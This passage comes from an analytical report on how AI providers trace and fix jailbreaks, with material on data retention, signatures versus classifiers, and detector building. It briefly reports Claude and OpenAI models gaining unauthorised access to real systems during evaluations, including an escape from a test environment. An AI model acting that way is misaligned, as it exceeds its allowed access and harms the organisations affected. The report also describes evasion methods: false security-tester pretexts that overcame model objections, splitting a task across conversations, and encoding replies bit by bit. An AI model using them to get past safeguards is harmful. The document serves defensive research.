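Anthropic itself noticed suspicious activity from one such campaign in mid-September 2025, and described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The operators had divided the work into tasks that looked innocent separately, and claimed to work for a legitimate security firm testing defences. In the ten days after detecting the activity, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts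 as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

Such monitoring can in principle supply all four dates, because the provider also has the earlier conversations. Anthropic published the approximate date of detection but not the date the group started, so outsiders can't work out how long the campaign went unnoticed. The ten days are the nearest published equivalent of a tracing delay, but they cover only one group's accounts, and Anthropic did not report a search for other people who had used the same pretext. The public account came about two months after detection, which is a reason not to treat the date of an announcement as the date of recognition.

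In the other well-documented case, investigators obtained the attacker's own records. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* summarises a report that OALABS, a malware research group, published in June 2026. An intruder with little skill had run his tools on a server he had broken into. The server's owner, who knew the OALABS researchers, noticed the intrusion and gave them a copy of the man's working directory. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, including the prompts, commands and models' reasoning. The intruder had used Claude Code and Codex to break into at least fourteen companies.

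Claude objected nine times during these sessions and Codex once, but the intruder got past the objections by claiming that he was carrying out an authorised security exercise. An objection counts as recognition by the provider only if it leads a person or a monitoring system to examine the account. SlashGear does not report whether either company had examined the intruder's activity before OALABS obtained the logs.

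Logs from an attacker's machine can date each use more directly than any other outside source. The published summary omits those dates, but the intruder used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out in November and December 2025, so sessions with those models took place at most about seven months before the June report. The recognition delay is unknown because there is no date for when Anthropic or OpenAI learned of the sessions.

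The intruder's excuse closely resembled the one used in the espionage campaign. Anthropic had known since September 2025 that attackers posed as security testers, yet a similar pretext worked on Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months later. SlashGear mentions another attack in 2026, on the Mexican government, in which the attackers claimed to be looking for flaws to earn a bounty.

If these count as one technique, Anthropic's repair delay had not ended when the intruder used it. If they count as separate jailbreaks, each has its own first use and its own delay. The technique is also hard to block because genuine testers make the same claim. OALABS warned that stricter refusals would hinder people trying to protect companies.

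### Which delays can be calculated

The cases with known dates give two upper limits on how long it took to fix a jailbreak and one on how long it took to notice one. The limit on noticing comes from a model that had been public for only three days.

| Case | Provider knew by | Recognition delay | Repair delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time Bandit, OpenAI | 16 December 2024 | Unknown | At most 45 days from CERT/CC's notice |
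| Inception, Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | Unknown | Unknown; reportedly working again after 20 months |
| Espionage campaign, Anthropic | Mid-September 2025 | Unknown, no published start date | Unknown; account bans over ten days |
| OALABS intruder, Anthropic and OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon report on Fable 5, Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | At most about 3 days | At most 19 days from the order |

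These cases can't be used to estimate a typical delay. The US government was paying attention to the Fable 5 repair, which was a condition of returning a major product to sale. The OALABS logs became public because a careless intruder picked a server whose owner knew malware researchers. The table would not include an attacker who used their own computer and attracted no attention.

No major provider appears to publish regular figures on how long it takes to recognise or fix jailbreaks. Anthropic has come closest to publishing the results of a search through old records, but it was looking for something other than jailbreaks. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine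 days later, reports that this disclosure led the company to review its existing test transcripts on a large scale. Anthropic found three earlier incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Anthropic has also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. According to Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the second report revealed that filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by Anthropic's contractors, so no jailbreak was needed to get past them. The eleven months include any time Anthropic took to close the gap after discovering it. Regular reports could give the same kind of figure for jailbreaks.

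## What providers keep and how far back a search can reach

How far back a provider can trace a newly recognised jailbreak technique depends on the product, the customer and the model. For some business customers, the provider has no conversations to search.

### What the records contain

The most useful record is the full text of a conversation, because the provider can run a new detector over text that an old one misclassified. The prompt shows how the user attempted the jailbreak, and the reply shows whether it worked and what the model disclosed. With prompts alone, a provider could find attempts but couldn't reliably tell which had succeeded.

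Models that work as agents also make tool calls, which are instructions to another program to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page. An investigator can use stored tool calls to reconstruct what an attacker did with the model, such as which systems the model tried to enter. Some of this evidence may be on the customer's systems. When Claude operates a computer, the customer's system captures and stores the screenshots and files, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which covers businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

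Classifier scores let a provider look again at conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag. But they can't replace the text, because the old classifier may have given a new jailbreak the same low score as a question about cooking.

Account and payment details help identify people. Once a search has found an account that used a technique, the provider can also examine other accounts with the same payment card or billing address. OpenAI classes account and billing information as "system data", separate from customers' content, so these links may remain after the conversations are deleted.

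### Retention terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's documentation for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, describes "abuse monitoring logs" that may contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their content left out of the logs under zero data retention. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review.

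Some features store text for reasons other than abuse monitoring. OpenAI's conversations feature, for example, keeps text until the customer deletes it. That text could be much older than the abuse logs, but OpenAI describes it as data the customer's application needs and lists it separately from abuse monitoring.

Under its API terms, Anthropic does not keep prompts and replies by default, except for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. By November 2026, these were three versions each of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for them. If its automated systems flag a chat or session with any model, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention.

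Anthropic keeps a few records for much longer. Its compliance service, which lets business customers retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their employees' machines, stores those transcripts for six years unless the customer sets a shorter period. A provider may therefore still have programming sessions from up to six years ago even if it has no API traffic from the previous month.

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud company instead. Under Anthropic's terms, data retained on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays in the cloud company's environment. AWS, the Amazon division that runs Bedrock, requires customers to choose the "provider_data_share" setting before they can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This setting instructs AWS to keep their data and share it with the model's developer as the developer requires. The two descriptions leave some doubt about when AWS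 would pass text to Anthropic, and therefore about who could search it.

### A 90-day delay and a 30-day window

In the invented timeline, somebody first uses a technique on day 0, and the provider recognises it on day 90 and searches its records on day 110. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days, the oldest one left dates from day 80, so the search can cover only 10 of the 90 days before recognition. If the technique was used at a steady rate, even a detector that misses nothing would find only about 11% of the uses before recognition.

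The provider can do better if it freezes its records, meaning that it stops deleting them, on the day it recognises the technique. Everything from day 60 onwards then survives, and the search reaches 30 of the 90 days, or 33%. Longer retention windows help more:

| Retention window | Days before recognition still searchable on day 110 | With records frozen on day 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 10 of 90 (11%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
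| 60 days | 40 of 90 (44%) | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| 90 days | 70 of 90 (78%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |

A provider has to stop deleting records before it knows whether anyone else used the technique, because each day it waits, it loses the oldest day of records. It also needs the right to keep them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* exempts conversations from deletion if they are "subject to a safety investigation", and OpenAI's terms allow longer storage to prevent harm. Both provisions could cover a pause in deletion, but it is less clear whether they would justify keeping every customer's conversations to find a few jailbreaks.

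Short storage also shortens the lags that a provider can measure. Without a freeze, a search on day 110 can't find any use more than 30 days old. With a freeze, it can find use up to 50 days old, back to day 60, because the 20 days for which the records were frozen are added to the 30-day window. The provider in the example would therefore report a detection lag of at most 50 days when the true figure was 110, and a recognition delay of at most 30 days when the true figure was 90. Those figures alone might suggest that its monitoring was quick. Reported lags mean little unless the provider also publishes its retention window and the date of any freeze.

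If the earliest use found dates from the first day or two of the surviving records, the technique was probably in use before those records begin. Even 90 days of records would have missed the start of most of the software attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied, although jailbreaks may be detected sooner.

### Why flagged records are a poor substitute

Anthropic keeps flagged content for two years, beyond the 30-day limit, but these records are the least likely to contain a jailbreak technique that the old classifier missed. An automated system selected them, and it was unlikely to flag a conversation if the jailbreak got past it.

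Suppose people used the technique in the timeline 10 times a day, for a total of 900 uses before recognition, and the old classifier flagged 2% of them. On day 110, the ordinary 30-day records contain 100 of those uses. The long-term store adds 2% of the 800 earlier ones, or 16, which raises the share a search can reach from 11% to 13%. Those 16 are also a poor guide to what the other users did, because something in them resembled an attack the classifier could already detect. The user may have been clumsy or combined several methods.

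The problem is smaller when a classifier flags a technique without stopping it. ChatGPT's filter kept removing CERT/CC's Time Bandit prompts while the model went on answering them, so a store of flagged conversations might well have contained early uses of that jailbreak. Providers that keep only flagged text have the worst version of the problem. OpenAI reserves the right to impose an arrangement called Safety Retention on particular customers who would otherwise have zero data retention, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It then keeps only the content that its classifiers detect as a possible violation, and may have people review it.

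A random sample would avoid this bias. If the provider in the example also kept a random 1% of all conversations for a year, it would have about eight uses from the first 80 days. It couldn't identify most of the users from those eight, but it could estimate the total number of uses and see that they began long before day 60. OpenAI's terms for one of its newer arrangements mention keeping "a sample of requests" as well as flagged content. The passage doesn't specify the sample's size or how OpenAI draws it.

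### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Before June 2026, businesses with sensitive data could use Anthropic's best models under zero data retention. On 9 June, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform that offered them. Its consumer plans did not change, because it already kept those conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that conversations are stored because some attacks become visible only when a classifier can compare many requests. These include automated attacks that try hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to find one that works, and espionage and extortion campaigns whose separate requests look harmless. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process,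 for instance after an automated system had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded every access.

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes a report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would endanger its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it too.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), regulated companies understood the security argument but still could not use the models. Making Anthropic another holder of their data meant notifying customers, reworking contracts and satisfying internal rules on storing sensitive material. Many also had to follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug safety reports. Their own staff were cleared to review such material,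 so the companies objected more to Anthropic's employees doing the review than to the review itself.

On 19 August, OpenAI announced a system for businesses called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across related conversations while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer had. When the system finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity. The customer can choose to send OpenAI the text to support an appeal or help an investigation.

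"Zero data retention" in this system means OpenAI keeps nothing. The conversations still exist, because no system can spot a pattern over several weeks without some record of those weeks. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He thought OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

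Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's position on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the text in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and receive the alerts themselves. Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, and Anthropic later extended this offer to Fable 5.2. The offer covers customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse.

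This temporary arrangement is hard to reconcile with the argument Anthropic had made in June. The company may have judged that established businesses posed little risk, or it may have decided that it couldn't afford to lose them to OpenAI. Either way, it accepted that if somebody used an unknown jailbreak through one of those accounts in the autumn of 2026 and no classifier flagged it, there would be no text to search later.

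Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened as a public beta on 23 November. It still requires 30 days of storage, but in the customer's own account, where Anthropic's software makes occasional 15-minute scans. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, when a scan finds something suspicious, the system creates a "Safety Case" with the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives only information about the case and can't open the conversations.

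OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In late November it started a closed test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and replies from OpenAI even while its models process them.

### Who can run a new detector over old text

The arrangements differ most in what happens after a provider recognises a technique and builds a detector for it.

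| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who can run a new detector over it | Who sees the result | In service by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 30-day storage | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | Anthropic, or the cloud company where it holds the text | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers can read flagged text | Yes, since 9 June |
| Temporary zero data retention on Fable | The provider keeps none, except flagged content | Nobody, for unflagged text | Nobody | Yes, for eligible customers |
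| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer | OpenAI's automated systems, or the customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Yes, rollout began in September |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Anthropic's or the cloud company's automated systems, or the customer | The customer in full; Anthropic sees case information | Public beta since 23 November |

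The entries for the two customer-held systems describe what the designs allow. OpenAI and Anthropic announced them as ongoing checks of recent traffic, and neither company promised in its announcement to run each new detector over everything in storage. Anthropic's system examines a "rolling window" of traffic, and Help Net Security noted in September that the company had not disclosed the window's length. If it is shorter than 30 days, it will not cover all the stored text.

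Amazon operates the safeguards on Bedrock, and Google operates them on the version of Claude it manages, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Amazon and Google would therefore have to receive a new detector before anyone could use it on the conversations held there.

A provider that can't read the matches needs the customer to say whether a flagged conversation was a jailbreak or ordinary work, and it can't study the text to learn how attackers varied the technique. Customers can read their own conversations, but they don't know what to look for unless the provider shares its detector or describes the jailbreak, and either could help an attacker if it leaked. If an attacker has used accounts at five companies, each company sees only its own part of the activity.

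A customer that controls its own storage could keep conversations for a year if its own rules allowed it, so a retrospective search could cover the whole 90 days before recognition. Customer control also makes a freeze harder, because the provider would have to ask each customer to stop deleting.

### The arguments for deleting and for keeping

Nearly all stored conversations are harmless, so most of the people who bear the risks of storage have nothing to do with jailbreaks. A stored conversation can leak, an employee can misuse it, or a court can order its disclosure. Access rules reduce some of these risks as long as the provider follows them. Deletion removes all of the risks, including unforeseen ones, and doesn't require the customer to trust anyone's future conduct.

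Companies may also use stored text for other purposes. Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, which relies on reporting by 404 Media, describes outside contractors who rate consumers' ChatGPT conversations to help improve later models. OpenAI removes personal details first, but acknowledges that its filter can miss some. Consumers can opt out, and the setting is off by default for business accounts. Anthropic has also promised not to train on business data without permission. Still, the contractors' work shows why a user might doubt that only safety staff will read a stored conversation.

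Keeping employees from reading the text answers only part of this objection, since software still analyses every conversation. The restriction may satisfy a law firm whose duties concern human readers, but not a customer who objects to any monitoring. Critics can also fairly ask why the period is 30 days. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic had argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" without showing that 30 days was the right length.

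The safety case for keeping text starts with the fact that a search can't find any earlier uses of a jailbreak if nobody has kept the text. The provider can't find out who used the jailbreak, what the model disclosed or whom to warn. The people it can't warn include some of its own customers. Anthropic has seen attackers use credentials stolen from businesses, and each request made with a stolen key can look like the owner's normal work. In one operation it reported in September 2026, an AI agent attacking roughly 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Accounts with zero data retention would be especially attractive to such an attacker if they were the only ones that left no record.

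This is a strong argument for keeping some text, but not for keeping any particular amount. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly defended storage as a way to catch harmful activity spread over several conversations, for which a few weeks may be enough. To find earlier uses of a newly recognized technique, a provider needs records covering the time between its first use and its recognition. If that delay is usually a week, 30 days of records is more than enough. If it is often several months, as it was for many software flaws, keeping records for 30 days causes most of the loss of privacy but recovers only a minority of the earlier uses.

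Customer-held storage makes longer retention periods easier to accept, but it leaves more of the investigation to the customer. Gogia remarked that zero data retention had moved the burden of investigation, not removed it. A large bank has a security team that can read the alerts and search its own records. At a company where nobody reads the alerts, the tracing delay continues even if the conversations are stored for a year.

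## Why a fixed signature rarely covers a class of jailbreaks

A provider that has kept its conversations still needs a way to find the ones that used the new technique. Software security teams often use signatures to look for known attacks. Signatures can also find exact copies of a jailbreak, but two people can use the same technique in prompts that share almost no phrases.

### Signatures, patches and classifier boundaries

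A signature is a pattern that a defender uses to recognise an attack. The defender searches traffic or stored records for the pattern and blocks or investigates whatever matches. This does not fix the weakness that the attack exploits, so if an attacker changes the part of the attack that the pattern describes, the signature stops matching and the attack still works.

A patch removes the flaw from the program. Any exploit that depended on the flaw then fails, however it was written, so the defender doesn't have to predict what later attacks will look like. With Log4Shell, the string that defenders searched for was a signature, and the corrected version of Log4j was the patch. A patch doesn't find earlier attacks, but an analyst can learn from it which step the attack required and write a signature for that step.

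A classifier boundary separates the conversations a safety classifier allows from those it blocks. Suppose a classifier scores each conversation from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8, and conversations using a new jailbreak score about 0.6. The provider can lower the threshold to 0.5, which blocks the jailbreak along with every harmless conversation that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. It can also retrain the classifier on examples of the jailbreak, so that similar conversations score higher. In both cases the model behind the classifier stays the same and could still produce the harmful answer.

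After the Amazon report on Fable 5, Anthropic moved a boundary of this kind by training its new classifier to block the behaviour the report described. The classifier may therefore stop prompts that the Amazon researchers never tried. The published block rate covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how likely that is.

| Measure | What the defender changes | Effect on an altered attack | Use on old records |
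| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | The patterns to look for | Misses it if the alteration affects the pattern | Finds earlier uses that contain the pattern |
| Patch | The flawed program | Stops it if it depends on the same flaw | None directly, but shows what to search for |
| Moved boundary | Which conversations the classifier blocks | Stops it if it scores like the known cases | Finds earlier uses that score above the threshold |

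### Wording, cause and context

Suppose a jailbreak prompt consists of ten phrases, each of which can be worded in five ways. The prompt then has 5<sup>10</sup> versions, or nearly 10 million, not counting translations or changes to the story around it. A signature for the full text of one version matches only that version, while a signature for one wording of one phrase matches a fifth of them, about 2 million, along with any harmless conversation that contains that wording.

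A jailbreak prompt only has to convey a meaning to a model that understands many phrasings and languages, whereas a software exploit has to reach a particular flaw. Different versions of a jailbreak may share only a pretext or a way of framing the request, which a detector has to interpret the text to find.

Engineers can usually trace a software vulnerability to a mistake in the code, such as a missing check on the size of an input. A jailbreak also lacks a single line of code to correct, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Jailbreaks often exploit an ability that users want. A model that can follow a novelist's fictional scenario can also follow one invented to disguise a request. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows for a higher rating when a technique "exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

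Even a signature that matches a prompt's wording perfectly may not show whether the request was legitimate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk group includes breaking into a company's systems to test its defences, which is ordinary work for security professionals. Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful requests in this group differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. An employee and an intruder could send the same prompt, so a signature would match both or neither. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to try to block the whole group until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

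This problem affects searches of old records as much as live blocking. A search for the pretext the OALABS intruder used would return records from many genuine testers and perhaps a few intruders. The provider would need evidence from outside the text to tell them apart.

The same model behaviour can also be more or less serious depending on the date. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak lets a model find the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic rates this as more serious in December 2021, when it assumes no other tool could find the flaw, than today, when every scanner detects it.

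### Tasks split across conversations

A user can also divide a harmful task so that no single conversation contains it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) called this a mosaic prompt in *LLM Censorship*. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions can be harmless on its own, so somebody who knows how they fit together could request them in separate conversations. A classifier that processes one conversation at a time receives only ordinary programming requests. A signature for the finished program would match nothing in the provider's records, because the user assembled the program elsewhere.

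Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that the method is limited because the user has to know which parts to request and how to combine them. At the extreme, a model will print any letter of the alphabet, but a user would already need to know the forbidden text to put the letters in order. Splitting a task is therefore most useful to people with some expertise, although a model might also explain how the parts fit together. With agents, a tool connected to the model may also combine harmless-looking outputs into a harmful action.

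Glukhov and colleagues also described a worst case in which a filter allows a model only two possible replies. If the model follows instructions well enough, each reply can still carry one bit of a forbidden text. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 conversations. No single reply would look wrong, but a provider that counted conversations by account would have a good chance of noticing so many. Stored records can also help reveal split tasks if the provider groups conversations by account before searching them. Spreading the work over several accounts or providers makes this much harder.

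### A formal limit on filtering by meaning

Glukhov and colleagues distinguished syntactic filters, which check whether a text contains a given pattern, from semantic filters, which judge what the text means. A signature is a syntactic filter, while most safety classifiers are meant to be semantic. They argued that no semantic filter can be perfect, so even a very good one would not fully solve the problem of endless rewording.

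Glukhov and colleagues' first argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that had to recognise every program that behaves as malware would need such a procedure. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and they conceded that it "does not technically apply" to real machines and texts of limited length. But they pointed out that checking what programs do is difficult in practice too, as malware detection shows.

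Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. The filter passes permitted replies and replaces any other reply with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Glukhov and colleagues also required the filter to treat a coded message like the original if the recipient can decode it, because the content is the same.

The proof uses a code that swaps any forbidden text *y* with any permitted text *z* and leaves every other text unchanged. If the user has told the model to apply this code, the reply *z* may stand for *y*. A filter that checks only the reply can't rule this out, so it has to forbid *z*. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so a consistent filter must forbid either every text or none.

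The proof assumes that the model can accurately apply any encoding the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues noted that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when doing this, but expected tools for running code to remove the limit. Programming agents now run code routinely, so the assumption is more plausible.

A more serious limitation is that the proof requires the filter to forbid any reply that could carry a forbidden message, however unlikely that is. Providers don't hold their filters to that standard, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a filter would fail. The swap would also be of little use to a real attacker, who would have to know the forbidden text in advance. A practical attack would need a general method such as encryption, and an encrypted reply looks unlike ordinary writing.

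The strict result also applies only to filters that see nothing but the reply. A conversation log contains the prompt as well, which may include the instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues accepted that the result does not cover filters that read both, although users could still split tasks to get past such filters. They also left out filters that read a model's internal state.

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system with both features. A probe that takes little compute checks all traffic using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Exchanges that look suspicious go to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. Anthropic reported the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it had tested, and said no universal jailbreak had been found at the time. These results come from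 the company's own tests and don't contradict the theorem, which rules out only a perfect filter of a narrower kind. To use such a probe on old conversations, a provider would probably have to run them through the model again, because a log of prompts and replies doesn't include activations.

Good results in a defence's first tests do not reliably predict how well it will hold up. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Their attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

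### Jailbreaks that a simple rule can catch

Some people use a jailbreak without rewriting it. Anyone who pasted one of the shared prompts that Shen and colleagues collected left the same text in the provider's records, so a signature copied from the public version would match it. Inception and the other jailbreak in the same CERT/CC report worked on different companies' models with almost no rewording, so several providers could have used the same signature.

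0DIN tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models and found that many stopped working. Its counts don't show whether Anthropic achieved this with fixed rules, better classifiers or a model that refuses more reliably.

Other jailbreaks leave strange-looking text. A rule can flag long runs of characters that resemble no language, even if nobody at the provider knows what they encode. Harmless conversations also contain such text, including file hashes, access keys and compressed data, so the matches would need a closer check.

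Copied prompts don't reliably show when people first used a technique. Some of the accounts that Shen and colleagues studied kept revising their jailbreaks for months. A signature taken from the final version might find everyone who copied it but miss the inventor's early attempts, which used different words.

### Variants of patched software flaws

Software defenders can't rely on fixed patterns either. Many of the hash searches in Bilge and Dumitras's study failed because the malware changed from copy to copy, and attackers often find a new way to exploit a flaw after the vendor has patched it.

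Stone (2022), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, reviewed the 18 exploited zero-days that came to light in 2022 up to 15 June. At least nine were variants of flaws that had already been patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days exploited in 2021. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) reports that 17 of the 41 for the whole year were variants, or 41%, up from 25% in 2020. These counts include only detected attacks. Defenders who have just studied one flaw may be more likely to notice an attack on a similar one, so variants could be less common among undetected attacks.

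Some of the original patches were too narrow. In two cases, one in Windows and one in Chromium, the code on which Google's Chrome browser is based, the makers blocked the route taken by the demonstration exploit but did not correct the underlying mistake, and attackers reached it by another route. A patch like that gives little more protection than a signature. In an iPhone case, the patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small.

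A later version of a program can also undo a patch. A separate post by Stone (2022) traces a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Similarly, an old jailbreak can work on a new model that lacks a protection an earlier model had.

In a more recent example, from July 2025, attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The security company Rapid7 reported that the attackers' exploit appeared to bypass a patch Microsoft had issued that month. The attackers also stole cryptographic keys that let them forge logins, so a new patch would not necessarily shut them out. The revision history of Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) lists advice on detecting the attack before it lists updates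 for the 2019 and 2016 versions of SharePoint. Organisations using those versions had to rely on detection and other temporary protections until the updates arrived.

Flaws that take several attempts to fix have their own research literature, including *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026), which studied vulnerabilities in open-source software that had needed more than one patch.

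### Recognising an attack and removing its cause

In a footnote to its June 2026 account of the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic wrote that software vulnerabilities are generally "more straightforwardly discovered and patched than LLM jailbreaks". The company had an interest in saying so, because it was explaining why nobody should expect a model without jailbreaks.

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim about patching. All 90 exploited zero-days that Charrier and colleagues recorded for 2025 have patches. Some of those patches may be incomplete, but an engineer who understands the underlying mistake can correct it, search the rest of the program for similar ones, and add a test that fails if the mistake returns. Stone recommended all of these steps and observed that fixing a zero-day in a popular product increasingly breaks other attackers' exploits that relied on the same flaw.

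Some software flaws are harder to trace to a mistake because the software works as its designers intended, but the design itself is insecure. Charrier and colleagues described such flaws in business appliances. They are harder for the maker to notice, but the maker can still change the design.

No comparable correction exists for most jailbreaks. A provider can move a classifier boundary or train the model to refuse more reliably, but these changes only make the technique work less often. Removing the cause would usually mean removing an ability that users want. Glukhov and colleagues considered restricting a model to prompts and replies that the provider had approved in advance. The provider could then, in principle, check every combination, but the model would be little more than a large lookup table.

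Providers do have an advantage in delivering a fix. Stone reported that Android patches took so long to reach users that attackers could keep exploiting publicly known flaws. A provider that runs its own model can protect every user of that service as soon as it deploys a new classifier.

The difference is smaller for recognising attacks. Malware and jailbreak writers can both change the surface of an attack, so defenders in both fields do better if they look for what the attack has to do. In software, this is often a narrow technical step that a short pattern can describe, but in a jailbreak it is usually a way of using meaning or context, so the detector has to be more complicated and will make more mistakes. A retrospective search only needs to recognise earlier uses of a technique, so it can succeed even if nobody knows how to fix the underlying weakness.

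## Building a detector from the first known examples

A provider that has just recognised a jailbreak technique may have only one or two examples of it. To build a detector, it confirms that the examples work, judges how dangerous the technique is and generates many similar prompts. It then adds harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, trains a classifier on the whole set, checks how often the classifier flags harmless requests, and deploys it. The time this takes counts towards the repair delay. The provider can later run the same classifier over old records.

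### Confirming a case and rating its severity

A harmful reply does not prove that the user found a jailbreak, because models sometimes answer undisguised harmful requests. The provider can check by resending the request without the unusual wording. If the model still answers, its ordinary refusals are at fault. If it refuses, the provider can try the same wording with unrelated harmful requests to see whether the technique is narrow or general.

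For cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic has proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, an early draft that scores a technique on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | 4 for expert-level output with severe consequences; 0 ends the scoring at CJS-0 |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability |
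| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Full score if it is public; 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The four scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

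Ease of weaponization and discoverability are meant to describe how quickly a jailbreak could become a real-world problem, so they matter most for how fast a provider should respond. However, the draft sets no response deadline for any level. Its stated purpose is to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing risk. A CJS-4 jailbreak is clearly more urgent than a CJS-2, but a provider would have to decide for itself whether to respond within hours or days.

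The discoverability score can also be too low at first. A technique that one researcher reports in confidence scores 0, even though other people may have found it independently. The provider can't rule this out until it searches its old conversations, and by then it will probably have decided how urgently to respond.

### Generating variants

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak may learn little more than the wording of that example. Peng and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model write more examples, a step they called proliferation. They gave the model a known jailbreak and a different harmful request, and asked it to write a new prompt that used the same strategy. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.

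Many of the variants were poor. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions had turned into a request for a device that could warn a community of an emergency. If a provider labels such a prompt as an attack, it trains its classifier to flag emergency planning, so a person or another model should check the variants first.

To compare ways of using these examples, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six published jailbreak strategies. These included encoding a request, hiding it inside another task and approaching a forbidden subject gradually over several messages. For each strategy, the benchmark has training examples, a test set of similar attacks and a test set of altered attacks, which might use a different encoding or an additional disguise. The three sets use different harmful requests, so a defence can't succeed by memorising the requests.

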